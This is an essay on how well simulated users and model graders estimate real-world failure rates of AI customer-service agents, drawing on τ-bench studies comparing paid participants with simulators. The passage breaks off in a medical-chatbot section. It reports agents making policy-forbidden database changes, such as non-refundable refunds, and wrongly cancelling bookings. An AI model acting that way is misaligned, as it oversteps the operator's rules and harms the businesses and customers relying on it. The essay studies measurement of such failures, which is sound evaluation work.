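# When generated conversations give valid estimates of how often AI agents fail in deployment

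## What a failure rate in deployment is and how generated conversations estimate it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example to cancel a booking, edit a file or send an email, usually while it talks with a person. Its deployment failure rate is the share of turns or tasks in real use in which it does a specified wrong thing, such as refunding a ticket that the airline's rules make non-refundable. A company needs some idea of this rate before it releases an agent, but can observe it only after release. Even then, observing it is slow and costly, and requires reading private conversations.

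Developers test agents on generated conversations, in which a language model writes the user's side, the surrounding material (such as tool results), or both. They count the agent's failures and calculate a failure rate. How closely this matches the rate in real use depends on how they built the conversations, and some uses of the estimate require a closer match than others.

### A sum over contexts

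A failure rate belongs to one kind of failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked twenty kinds for one OpenAI model, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use, and estimated each separately. For any one kind, the rate is a sum over all contexts c:

failure rate = Σ p(c) × q(c)

A context is everything available to the agent when it must respond: the conversation so far, its instructions, and the results its tools have returned. The first factor, p(c), is how common that context is in real use. The second, q(c), is the probability that the agent fails in it. This is a probability because a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same context can produce a good answer nine times and a bad one the tenth. Most benchmarks run each prompt once. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language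 Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) proposes running the same prompt many times to estimate q(c) properly. This is sound, but it doesn't measure p(c).

Social media companies use the same calculation. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) define the prevalence of policy-violating content on Pinterest as the share of views that went to it. A violating post therefore counts once for every view it received, and a post that nobody saw doesn't count.

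The weights can change the estimate substantially. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran customer-service agents through 2,160 simulated episodes and recorded every change they made to the company's database. In the runs without extra safeguards, the agents made a change that the policy forbade in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail episodes, or 11.1% overall. The overall rate depends on the test's mix of episodes, which, judging from the three figures, was a little over half airline. If a company used the same agents but only a tenth of its customers were asking about flights and the rest about retail, it should expect a rate of 0.1 × 19.3% + 0.9 × 0.8%, or about 2.7%, roughly a quarter of the test's overall rate.

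### How testers make the conversations

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) describes the structure that most tests of customer-service agents share. A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) covers one domain, such as an airline's help desk. It includes a set of tools, a database of customers and bookings, and a policy document that states what the agent may do. Each task adds a description of what the user wants, a starting state for the database, and the behaviour the testers expect. A user simulator, which is a language model instructed to play the customer, receives the description and opens the conversation. The agent replies and calls its tools, and the simulator answers, until the customer's business is finished or the conversation reaches a turn limit. Then a grader, which may be a program or another model, labels the result as a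 failure or not.

People curated the tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test of this sort, but newer pipelines leave that to a model as well. IntellAgent, a pipeline that Koren and colleagues study, splits the policy into procedures such as booking a flight and builds a graph in which each node is a rule. Each edge has a score for how likely its two rules are to come up in the same conversation. A random walk through the graph picks a handful of rules, a model writes both a customer request that involves all of them and the correct response, and the pipeline fills in a matching customer and reservation. By default, a language model supplies the edge scores, so they are in effect its guess at p(c), made without call-centre logs.

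Other pipelines use more material from people. *DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) started from an older collection of role-played dialogues whose makers had kept the players' instructions. One player had a flowchart of the task, and the other had a persona, a task and a goal. Burdisso and colleagues gave the same instructions to two language models, told the one playing the user not to volunteer every detail at the start, and kept 2,134 dialogues. They then made altered copies in which the agent departs from the procedure, and had 30 annotators check a sample. The annotators confirmed whether the agent followed the procedure and where it departed from it, but not whether a real customer would have written the user's messages.

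Much of the appeal of generated conversations is their speed. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 simulated conversations at the bank Nubank ran in under ten minutes. But this speed lets mistakes into the "expected behaviours" that agents are graded against. When Koren and colleagues reviewed low-scoring generated airline tasks, they found expected behaviours that skipped a required confirmation, got the compensation wrong, or included actions the policy forbids. An agent that followed the policy would fail such a task.

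### Four places where the estimate goes wrong

A test's estimate of the deployment failure rate can be wrong because of the mix of contexts, the behaviour of the user or attacker, the environment, or the grader.

Test builders often distort the mix, p(c), on purpose. Koren and colleagues score a benchmark higher when its tasks break more of the company's rules and when at least three tasks break each rule. This makes sense for testing every rule, but it produces a mix of customers unlike that of any real help desk. The distortion is greater in attack benchmarks, which contain only attacks, while an agent in real use may rarely meet one.

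User behaviour is harder to model, because a conversation has many turns and each message from the user depends on what the agent just wrote. If the simulator is clearer or more patient than real customers, the agent never reaches the confused conversations in which it would have failed. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the general point that past conversations alone cannot identify the process that produces the user's next message. A tester can always write down a probability distribution over messages, but future users may not follow it.

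The environment covers the tools, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and any safeguards around the agent. Nubank's tests replace every tool that changes something with a stand-in that returns a plausible answer, so that no real money moves. *Screen Before You Serve* notes that, as a result, the tests don't examine delays, lasting changes to accounts or the behaviour of the bank's own systems. They would miss an agent that fails when a payment times out.

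Williams and colleagues found that errors from the environment and errors from the mix sometimes went in opposite directions and partly cancelled. A close match between a test and real use is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the next model may change one error and not the other.

### When the grader is wrong

When failures are rare, grader error can be the largest source of error in the estimated rate. Suppose an agent reveals another customer's address in 0.01% of its turns, and the grader catches every leak but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the good turns. A million turns contain 100 leaks and 999,900 good turns, so the grader flags all 100 leaks and about 1,000 good turns. With about 1,100 flags, the tester reports a failure rate of 0.11%, which is eleven times the true rate. About ten of every eleven flags are false.

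Dobi and colleagues give the general relation:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Recall is the share of real failures that the grader catches. In the example, it hardly affects the number of flags, since a grader that missed half the leaks would still produce about 1,050. This is why the Pinterest team tunes its grader primarily to avoid false positives, while keeping recall above a set minimum.

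Solving the relation for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to interpret imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts it, with confidence intervals, to models that grade other models. It works well for common failures, but for rare ones it needs a very precise false-positive rate. If the tester in the example believed that the grader flagged 0.09% of good turns when it really flagged 0.1%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.02%, double the real one. If the tester believed 0.11%, the corrected rate would be roughly zero. To estimate the false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 100,000 good turns. It is usually less work to have someone read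 the 1,100 flags. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent deletes a database so rarely that people can check each alarm by hand, and that the evaluator should worry about the cases that raised no alarm.

An automatic check can miss many failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in Singapore, using generated conversations of five to nine user turns. The automatic quality gate failed none of 100 conversations, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The model behind the gate could detect some faults. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or the order confirmation. It filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form offered only three headings and none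 of them fitted, and the gate did not use the form anyway. The 0% catch rate came from a faulty setup at one company, so it isn't evidence of a typical rate. But the correction formula can't help in such a case, because it scales up the measured failure rate, which here is zero.

Consistency also does not distinguish a good grader from a bad one. In Im's episodes, a model judge that graded the same transcript twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which inspects the final state of the database, in only 56.2% of episodes. Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent had made a forbidden change, often in conversations that ended politely. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it was allowed to read, and a stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but failed most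 of the correct episodes, which is the worse mistake when estimating how often a rare failure occurs. A simple rule that compared whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred also caught all 11, but it relies on the benchmark's answer key, which is not available for live traffic.

### Four uses of a test

How much of this matters depends on the claim. People use tests to support four kinds of claim, and each requires more of the test than the one before.

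1. Showing that a failure can happen. One confirmed instance is enough, however contrived the conversation. The context only has to be possible. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study in which physicians put 222 medical questions to four public chatbots and judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. That settles whether these chatbots can give dangerous advice. It does not estimate how often they do so in routine use.

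2. Ranking models. The test may exaggerate failures as much as it likes, provided it leaves the models in the right order. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) describes a contest in which scores on private test cases fell 11.3 points below those on public ones while the rankings still correlated. Order is more robust than level, then, but it is not safe either: the same paper cites correlations between rankings on different agent benchmarks that ran from 0.32 to 0.85.

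3. Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall. The claim is now about real use, and about one particular failure when a new model replaces an old one. A constant bias does little harm here, but it shrinks the signal. With the grader from the example above, a doubling of the true rate from 0.01% to 0.02% moves the measured rate from 0.11% to 0.12%. In a test of 100,000 turns that is ten extra flags, well within chance. And the change in the model has to outweigh any change in what users ask for.

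4. Estimating the rate itself. Nothing cancels any more. The mix, the users, the environment and the grader must all be right, or the tester must know the size of each error and correct for it. Williams and colleagues, who score their forecasts separately on direction and on level, call the second "the most ambitious measure of success". A company needs it to decide whether a failure is tolerable at all, or how many staff it will take to clean up afterwards.

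### The argument over external validity

Psychologists and education researchers were debating artificial tests long before language models existed. Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity in 1957, and Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) made the distinction standard. Internal validity is whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment. External validity is which "populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables" the effect extends to. These categories fit agents fairly well. The populations are the users and their requests, the settings are the tools and safeguards, and the measurement is the grader. The treatment is the model, and the version a company tests may differ from the one it ships. Campbell and Stanley also warned that the two kinds of validity often conflict.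 With a scripted user and a mock database, a tester can work out exactly why an agent failed, but loses some of that control as the test becomes more like real traffic.

A third idea, construct validity, comes from psychological testing in the 1950s and concerns whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) restates the classic criteria that tests of the same thing should agree with each other and not with tests of something else. A judge that passes forbidden cancellations because the conversation ended nicely lacks construct validity, even if the simulated customers behave like real ones.

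On one view, a test need not resemble ordinary life. In a 1983 article titled *In Defense of External Invalidity*, the psychologist Douglas Mook objected that critics were faulting laboratory studies for failing to do something they were never meant to do. An artificial finding can be useful because it shows what can occur, "even if it rarely does". Safety testers who write hostile or bizarre scenarios can make the same argument. If ordinary traffic contains one catastrophic failure in ten million conversations, a tester using a realistic sample will probably never see it, so realism would make the test worse at finding such failures.

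The other side is concerned with people who read a benchmark score as a failure rate, and published benchmarks give little support for that reading. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, fewer than a third compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The most important finding for failure rates is that only 17.1% drew any of their test items at random from a defined set of tasks. Without random sampling, or known weights that correct for its absence, a score of 5% can't be read as a 5% failure rate outside the benchmark. The review leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, most of the benchmarks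 it covers measure ability rather than harm, and its reviewers agreed with each other only moderately. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on a wider literature and similarly concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world.

The two positions are compatible because they are about different claims. A stress test supports the first use in the list above and sometimes the second, but quoting its percentage as the fourth is a mistake. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the general error of treating observations made for one purpose as evidence for another, which people can make even with accurate numbers. Nubank uses simulation to find faults and refine candidate agents, but decides whether to deploy them based on results with live customers. Mukundan and colleagues ask anyone who states a rate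 to say which users and which kind of interaction the test conversations represent, and to give a reason to believe it, which few benchmark papers do.

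## Customer-service agents tested by simulated customers and by people

A direct way to check a user simulator is to give its instructions to a person and see whether the agent fails as often. Two studies from 2026 did this with τ-bench. They kept the tasks, agent, database and scoring the same, so any difference in the failure rate must come from how the user behaves. Neither study tests the mix of requests, which the makers of the benchmark chose.

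### How τ-bench works

Shunyu Yao and colleagues released τ-bench in 2024. It has 115 retail tasks, such as changing an order or returning a delivered item, and 50 airline tasks, such as booking or cancelling a flight. Each task includes instructions for the customer that the agent never sees. In one retail task, the customer wants to swap the desk lamp in a recent order for the cheapest one available, have any price difference go to a gift card, and be told the total refund. The agent has to find the right order, pick the right lamp, follow the shop's policy and update the database.

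A program then scores the result. The agent succeeds only if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain every piece of information the customer asked for (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). An agent fails if it swaps the lamp but sends the difference to a credit card, or if it does everything else right but never states the total. "Failure" therefore covers both a forgotten number and a refund the policy forbids. Later audits also found faulty tasks and scoring rules in the benchmark. These faults affect the absolute rates but are the same for human and simulated customers.

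### 451 people in the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Each participant read a task card, chatted as the customer it described with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Zhou and colleagues then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

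The agent failed in 36.4% of conversations with people. It failed less often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and the most favourable one gave a failure rate of 22.2%, which is too low by a factor of about 1.6. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, since the rate with people comes from 495 conversations and has a standard error of about two percentage points. But 22.2% is the most extreme result from 31 simulators, and most of the others came closer to the rate with people.

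Four of the 31 simulators were smaller models that their makers had fine-tuned to imitate users or to sound human. The agent succeeded less often with each of these four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to follow the card, and some of them occasionally greeted the agent as if they were the customer-service representative. A simulator can therefore make the agent's task too hard by not following the card, as well as too easy by being helpful.

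The human rate is also biased. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant made a reasonable effort to play the role and did not invent facts. One of the researchers labelled 51 conversations by hand and found that the model had wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. Some screening is necessary with paid participants, but it probably removes confused customers along with careless ones, and the agent may well have failed more often with the confused ones.

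### What simulated customers do differently

The table compares people with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that many tests have used as the simulated customer. The figures are shares of the customer's messages.

| Customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
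| Switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tend to give their details all at once. UserLM-8B, one of the fine-tuned models, averaged 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and a postcode. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and, when asked later which order it was, answered "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave these details in full sentences, added before being asked that it didn't have the order number, and specified how the refund should be made. The conversation took three turns with GPT-4o and eight with the person.

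The difference in how simulated customers and people react to errors may matter more for harmful failures. In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, said it didn't know which booking was meant, and told the agent to add three bags to a different one. A customer who approves whatever the agent has found will not expose an agent that acts on the wrong record. This is one chosen example, though, and the overall figures on error reactions are weaker evidence than they appear, because Zhou and colleagues counted words such as "frustrated", "unacceptable" and "instead" in all of the customer's messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

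Seshadri and colleagues found a similar difference in manners with different participants and a different agent. Polite phrases appeared in 39.2% of the simulated customer's messages and 19.9% of people's, and questions appeared in 18.8% and 9.8%. However, the conversations had about the same number of turns and the messages were about the same length, so the difference in politeness is more consistent across the two studies than the difference in length.

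### Human-like behaviour and accurate failure rates

To compare the 31 simulators, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. It starts from a similarity score for each measured habit:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) ÷ (simulator's rate + people's rate)

A simulator scores 100 on a behavior if its rate equals people's. GPT-4o's rate of very short messages was 1.0%, against 29.0% for people, which scores about 7. Its politeness scores about 48. Averaging such scores gives one figure each for communication style, how information is revealed, clarification, and reactions to errors. A fifth figure measures whether the simulator answers the survey as people do, and a sixth is 100 × (1 − calibration error). The index is the mean of all six. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when the groups of people are compared with each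 other.

Calibration error is the only one of the six that concerns how often the agent fails. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty, where a task's difficulty is the agent's average success rate over all the simulators, and calculated:

calibration error = Σ (share of tasks in the group) × |success rate with simulator − success rate with people|

Because the calibration error uses the absolute value of each gap, it is never smaller than the gap in the overall success rate. If a simulator has a calibration error of 0.10, the overall success rate it gives is therefore within ten percentage points of the rate measured with people.

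On this measure, some simulators are about as good as people. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.096, compared with 0.081 between two groups of people. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest error of the 31 simulators, also 0.081, followed by two others at 0.086 and 0.087. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved very little like a person. It scored 26.4 on communication style, where people scored 87.4, and its index of 60.3 was the fourth-lowest. GPT-5.1 had one of the higher indices, 73.5, but its calibration error of 0.172 was among the worst.

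The simulator's style may still matter. GPT-5.2 may handle curt customers as well as polite ones, so the style doesn't affect its failure rate. Or the effects of the simulator being too clear and of its own mistakes may cancel out, in which case the match could disappear with a different agent.

The measure is also coarse. The 165 tasks are split into five groups of about 33, and two samples of 33 conversations with identical customers would typically differ by up to nine points by chance. Most of the 0.081 difference between groups of people could therefore be noise. A simulator that reaches 0.08 does as well on this test as groups of people do, but the test could not have detected a bias of a few points. Such a bias is tolerable when the agent fails in a third of conversations, but it would be several times the actual rate of a failure that occurs in one conversation out of a hundred.

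Better prompts have not fixed the problem so far. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to rewrite the instructions for GPT-5-mini, telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on those tasks, and the simulator revealed less at the start. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, up from 7% with the original prompt and further from the 6% among people. Emotional language became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Fifty tasks are few for this measure, and this was one attempt with one model, so it shows only that an obvious fix can make the scores worse.

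Simulated customers may not improve as models get stronger. Except within OpenAI's GPT series, the models that people preferred in general chat were not reliably better at playing customers.

### Eighteen tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues used only the retail tasks and an agent built on GPT-4o. Before involving people, they varied just the model that simulated the customer. Over all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Failure rates therefore ranged from 24.1% to 33.0%, a factor of almost 1.4, depending on the choice of simulator, which many benchmark reports treat as a technical detail.

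They then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each four tasks from a set of 18. They chose the 18 by running the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then taking three tasks for each number of successful runs, from zero to five.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, about five points below its simulated average on the same 18 tasks. That simulated average is 50% because the selection has equal numbers of tasks with simulated success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Comparing 45.2% with the 67.8% above would exaggerate the gap to more than 20 points, because the 67.8% covers all the retail tasks and the 18 include a much larger share of hard tasks.

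The average gap is small, but the gaps are larger at some levels of difficulty. The calibration error was 0.151 (reported as 15.1). The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator three times out of five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

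Some of this must be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme when measured again. With only five runs, an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five about a third of the time, and the task will then count as one where the agent never succeeds. How much regression to the mean explains depends on how the true rates vary across tasks. If they are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the tasks that failed all five times have an average true rate of 1/7, or 14%. If the spread leans towards easy tasks enough to give the observed average of 67.8%, the figure is roughly 19%. Under these assumptions, between about half and two thirds of the 30.8% would have appeared if Seshadri and colleagues had run the same simulator again.

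The remaining 11 to 17 points may reflect a real difference between people and the simulator, but they rest on only three tasks, and a different sample of three could easily move the expected figure by seven or eight points. The evidence of a difference is stronger for moderately difficult tasks, although it also comes from only three. By the same reasoning, the simulator's true rate on those tasks would be 57% to 62%, still far above the 39.0% with people.

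The levels are unstable. In a further experiment, Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use polite phrases sparingly, ran the 18 tasks five more times, and found that 11 moved to a different level. They take this as a sign that the wording of the prompt affects difficulty. But if the true rates were evenly spread, about 11 tasks would have changed level in a repeat with the same prompt. A better design would use one set of simulated runs to sort the tasks and a fresh set to compare with people. Zhou and colleagues' difficulty groups are much less affected by this instability because they average over 31 simulators.

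### Differences between groups of people

All participants drew their tasks from the same 18, so regression to the mean cannot explain the differences between groups. In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues recruited white participants who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the white participants and 39.4% of those with the Black participants. The difference was statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among participants aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%, though the smaller of these two groups had only 22 people.

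The simulated average of 50% is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and eleven points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Errors at different levels partly cancel within each group, so the calibration error was 0.117 even for the first group, compared with 0.203 for the second. Among people aged 18 to 34, the success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences were not statistically significant.

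Because race and dialect coincided in the American sample, the study can't show that dialect itself caused the failures. Whatever the cause, the failure rate measured with people depends on who took part, so a simulator that matches one group of participants may give the wrong rate for a company with different customers.

### Who caused the failure

A failed task is not always the agent's fault. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with the simulator and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure.

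| Cause of the failure | Simulated customer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

With the simulator, half of the tasks failed and the agent alone was responsible for about half of those failures, so the agent alone caused a failure in roughly 24% of conversations. With people, 54.8% of the tasks failed and the agent alone was responsible for a quarter of those failures, or 13% of conversations. If shared failures also count against the agent, the figures are 26% with the simulator and 20% with people. The samples are small, but they suggest that on these tasks, testing with τ-bench's simulator overstated how often the agent itself goes wrong and slightly understated how often the task fails.

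Seshadri and colleagues also report a more specific count, which comes close to measuring harmful failures. They recorded how often the agent took an action that the task didn't call for, such as wrongly cancelling an item. This happened in 5.6% of conversations with the simulator and in 7.6% to 13.3% of conversations with people, depending on the group, so the simulated rate was too low by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. The simulated rate has a wide margin of error because it represents only about five conversations out of 90. But the rate was higher for every group of people, so the simulator made the agent look safer.

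### When people and the program disagree

Zhou and colleagues surveyed participants on whether the agent had completed their task. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as successes. These percentages imply that participants judged about 68% of all conversations successful, which is close to the 63.6% that the program passed. Comparing only the totals would therefore hide how often the participants and the program disagreed.

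Both the program's verdicts and the participants' judgments can be wrong. A program that accepts only one final state will fail an agent that solved the problem in another legitimate way, and it gives a completed task and a correct refusal the same label. Participants couldn't check the database or the airline's rulebook. A customer who receives a refund against the rules is likely to be happy with it, so customer satisfaction is a poor way to detect an agent that breaks its operator's rules in the customer's favour, though it is useful evidence about the quality of a service.

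Simulated customers cannot replace the survey. GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings than people did on whether it seemed human and whether they would use it again, but slightly lower ratings on whether it completed the task.

### Paid participants are not customers

Participants in both studies were playing a role, which affects the human rates in ways that are hard to measure. Unlike real customers, they had to learn what they had bought from a card, which could contain several conditions ("if no keyboard has all three features, exchange only the thermostat") and which they could misread. Some of the 62.2% of failures that Seshadri and colleagues attribute to people may be misreadings that would not happen in a real shop. These would make agents look worse with participants than they would with customers.

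Other differences work in the opposite direction. Participants have no money at stake and no flight to catch, so they have little reason to lie about when they bought a ticket, demand an exception or give up halfway. They also ask only for what is on the card, and Seshadri and colleagues told them not to make up information beyond the instructions. The tests therefore omit requests that no card covers, which a live help desk will receive.

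The human rates are therefore a better reference than rates from another simulator, but they are not deployment failure rates. Each study also tested only one agent with its human participants. Zhou and colleagues reran five of their simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the simulators' order on the User-Sim Index stayed largely the same, but they still compared those simulators with people who had talked to GPT-5.2.

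### Simulators built on real users

Several groups have tried to improve the simulators by basing them on what real people write. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used language models for maths tutoring or writing documents. They tested how closely the simulators' messages resembled people's and whether the simulators' ratings of the assistant agreed with human ratings. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style came close to human judgments. This is encouraging for using simulators to rank assistants, but the study compared ratings of tutors and writing assistants and did not examine how often an agent with access to a database does something wrong.

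Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to τ-bench in *RealUserSim*. They took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and had GPT-4o write a profile for each of 7,275 users. Each profile has up to 15 instructions, such as to repeat words for emphasis or to leave out the full stop in one-line replies. Most instructions include examples from the user's own messages. A model judge compared simulated conversations with the originals and decided whether the two users matched on each of five traits. The match rate was 24.2% without profiles and 45.3% with them. Almost all simulated users matched on technical knowledge even without profiles. On the other four traits, including style and patience, profiles raised the rate from 6–8% to 26–39%.

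On τ-bench, the profiles lowered the average success rate of an agent built on GPT-4.1 from 48.3% to 45.1% in the airline tasks and from 68.4% to 64.9% in the retail tasks. The transcripts show that an ordinary writing style can lead to a harmful failure. In one task, the customer wanted to cancel two bookings and keep the other passengers' bookings. The plain simulator stated this explicitly. With the profile of a terse user, it told the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. In another task, the customer was supposed to ask for compensation. With the profile of a user who writes in capitals, the simulator wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS", and the agent treated this as a request to cancel.

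Agents could plausibly fail in these ways with real customers, so the profiles are useful for finding faults. It is unclear whether they also make the estimated failure rate more accurate. The average drop of about three points is in the direction that Zhou and colleagues' results would suggest, but Zhu and colleagues had no human success rate to compare it with. The drop is also smaller than the noise. When Zhu and colleagues assigned the profiles to tasks at random three times, the results for a given simulator varied by an average of 8.0 points in the airline tasks and 5.9 in the retail tasks.

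The choice of model to play the customer mattered far more than the profile. Without any profile, the same agent's failure rate on the same retail tasks ranged from 22.8% with GPT-4o as the customer to 49.1% with GPT-5-mini, more than twice as high.

Zhu and colleagues also found a problem in τ-bench's own cards, many of which instruct the simulator to be upset or insistent. Models respond to these instructions very differently. When told to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3 wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o said that it was really upset. With GPT-4o as the customer, removing such instructions raised the agent's success rate on the retail tasks from 60.5% to 77.2%. Some of the benchmark's difficulty therefore comes from the simulator acting the customer badly.

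*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) provides the missing comparison with human users. Kantharuban and Mueller took 483 of the conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time, and checked how close various simulators came to this rate. They included their own method, CUE, which learns a numerical representation of how users behave from about 170,000 conversations and turns it into instructions for the simulator. The table gives the gap between the simulated and human success rates when the methods drew users at random, without access to the conversation being predicted.

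| Model playing the customer | No profile | RealUserSim profile | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 35 points | 32 points |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 31 points | 12 points |

The profiles from RealUserSim brought the simulated success rate closer to the human one with one model and moved it further away with the other two. CUE clearly helped with one model. PPol, which generates personas to make simulated users more realistic, scored best on one measure of natural behaviour when Gemini played the customer, but its success rate was 34 points from the human one. A model may follow a profile's instructions on how to write so closely that it neglects the task, which would explain why the plain simulator often gives the better estimate even though it sounds least like a person. Zhou and colleagues recommend using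 simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. The results from that smaller set can also be used to correct the simulated rate.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replayed 351 sessions with agents that build apps, documents and designs. The sessions came from real users who wanted the work done, rather than paid role-players. The researchers then used six simulators to rank nine agents. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* came closest to the ranking based on real users' reactions, with a rank correlation of 0.67, which means it put about 6 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. The simulator that best reproduced real users' overall behaviour had a correlation of 0.44, or about 10 pairs in the wrong order. The same language model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so its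 biases may have raised the agreement.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also deliberately damaged their simulators to test whether the usual quality measures would detect it. They instructed one version to approve the agent's work even when it was broken. The behavioural index from the τ-bench study barely distinguished conversations with this version from normal ones, scoring 0.55 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Simulators sometimes approve broken work without being instructed to. In one session, the user asked for a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the image files, and another delivered only text prompts for making them with some other tool. The undamaged simulated user called both results perfect. In τ-bench, the database check would still catch this kind of failure, but a test that relies on the simulated customer's verdict would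 count it as a success.

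## Medical and crisis conversations with simulated patients and real users

Simulated customers in τ-bench get instructions on what to ask for, but people who consult a chatbot about a symptom often don't know which details matter or which of its suggestions to take seriously. A simulated patient therefore has to match real people in both what they tell the chatbot and what they do with its answer.

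### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized experiment that covers both simulated patients and real users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone with symptoms at home, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups had a chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers, in which participants chose a course of action and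 named the conditions behind their choice.

The same models also answered the questions alone, given the full text of the scenario. Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient consulting one of the three chatbots. They ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and chatbot, 300 in all. The table restates the results as failure rates.

| Who answered | Named no relevant condition | Chose the wrong course of action |
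|---|---|---|
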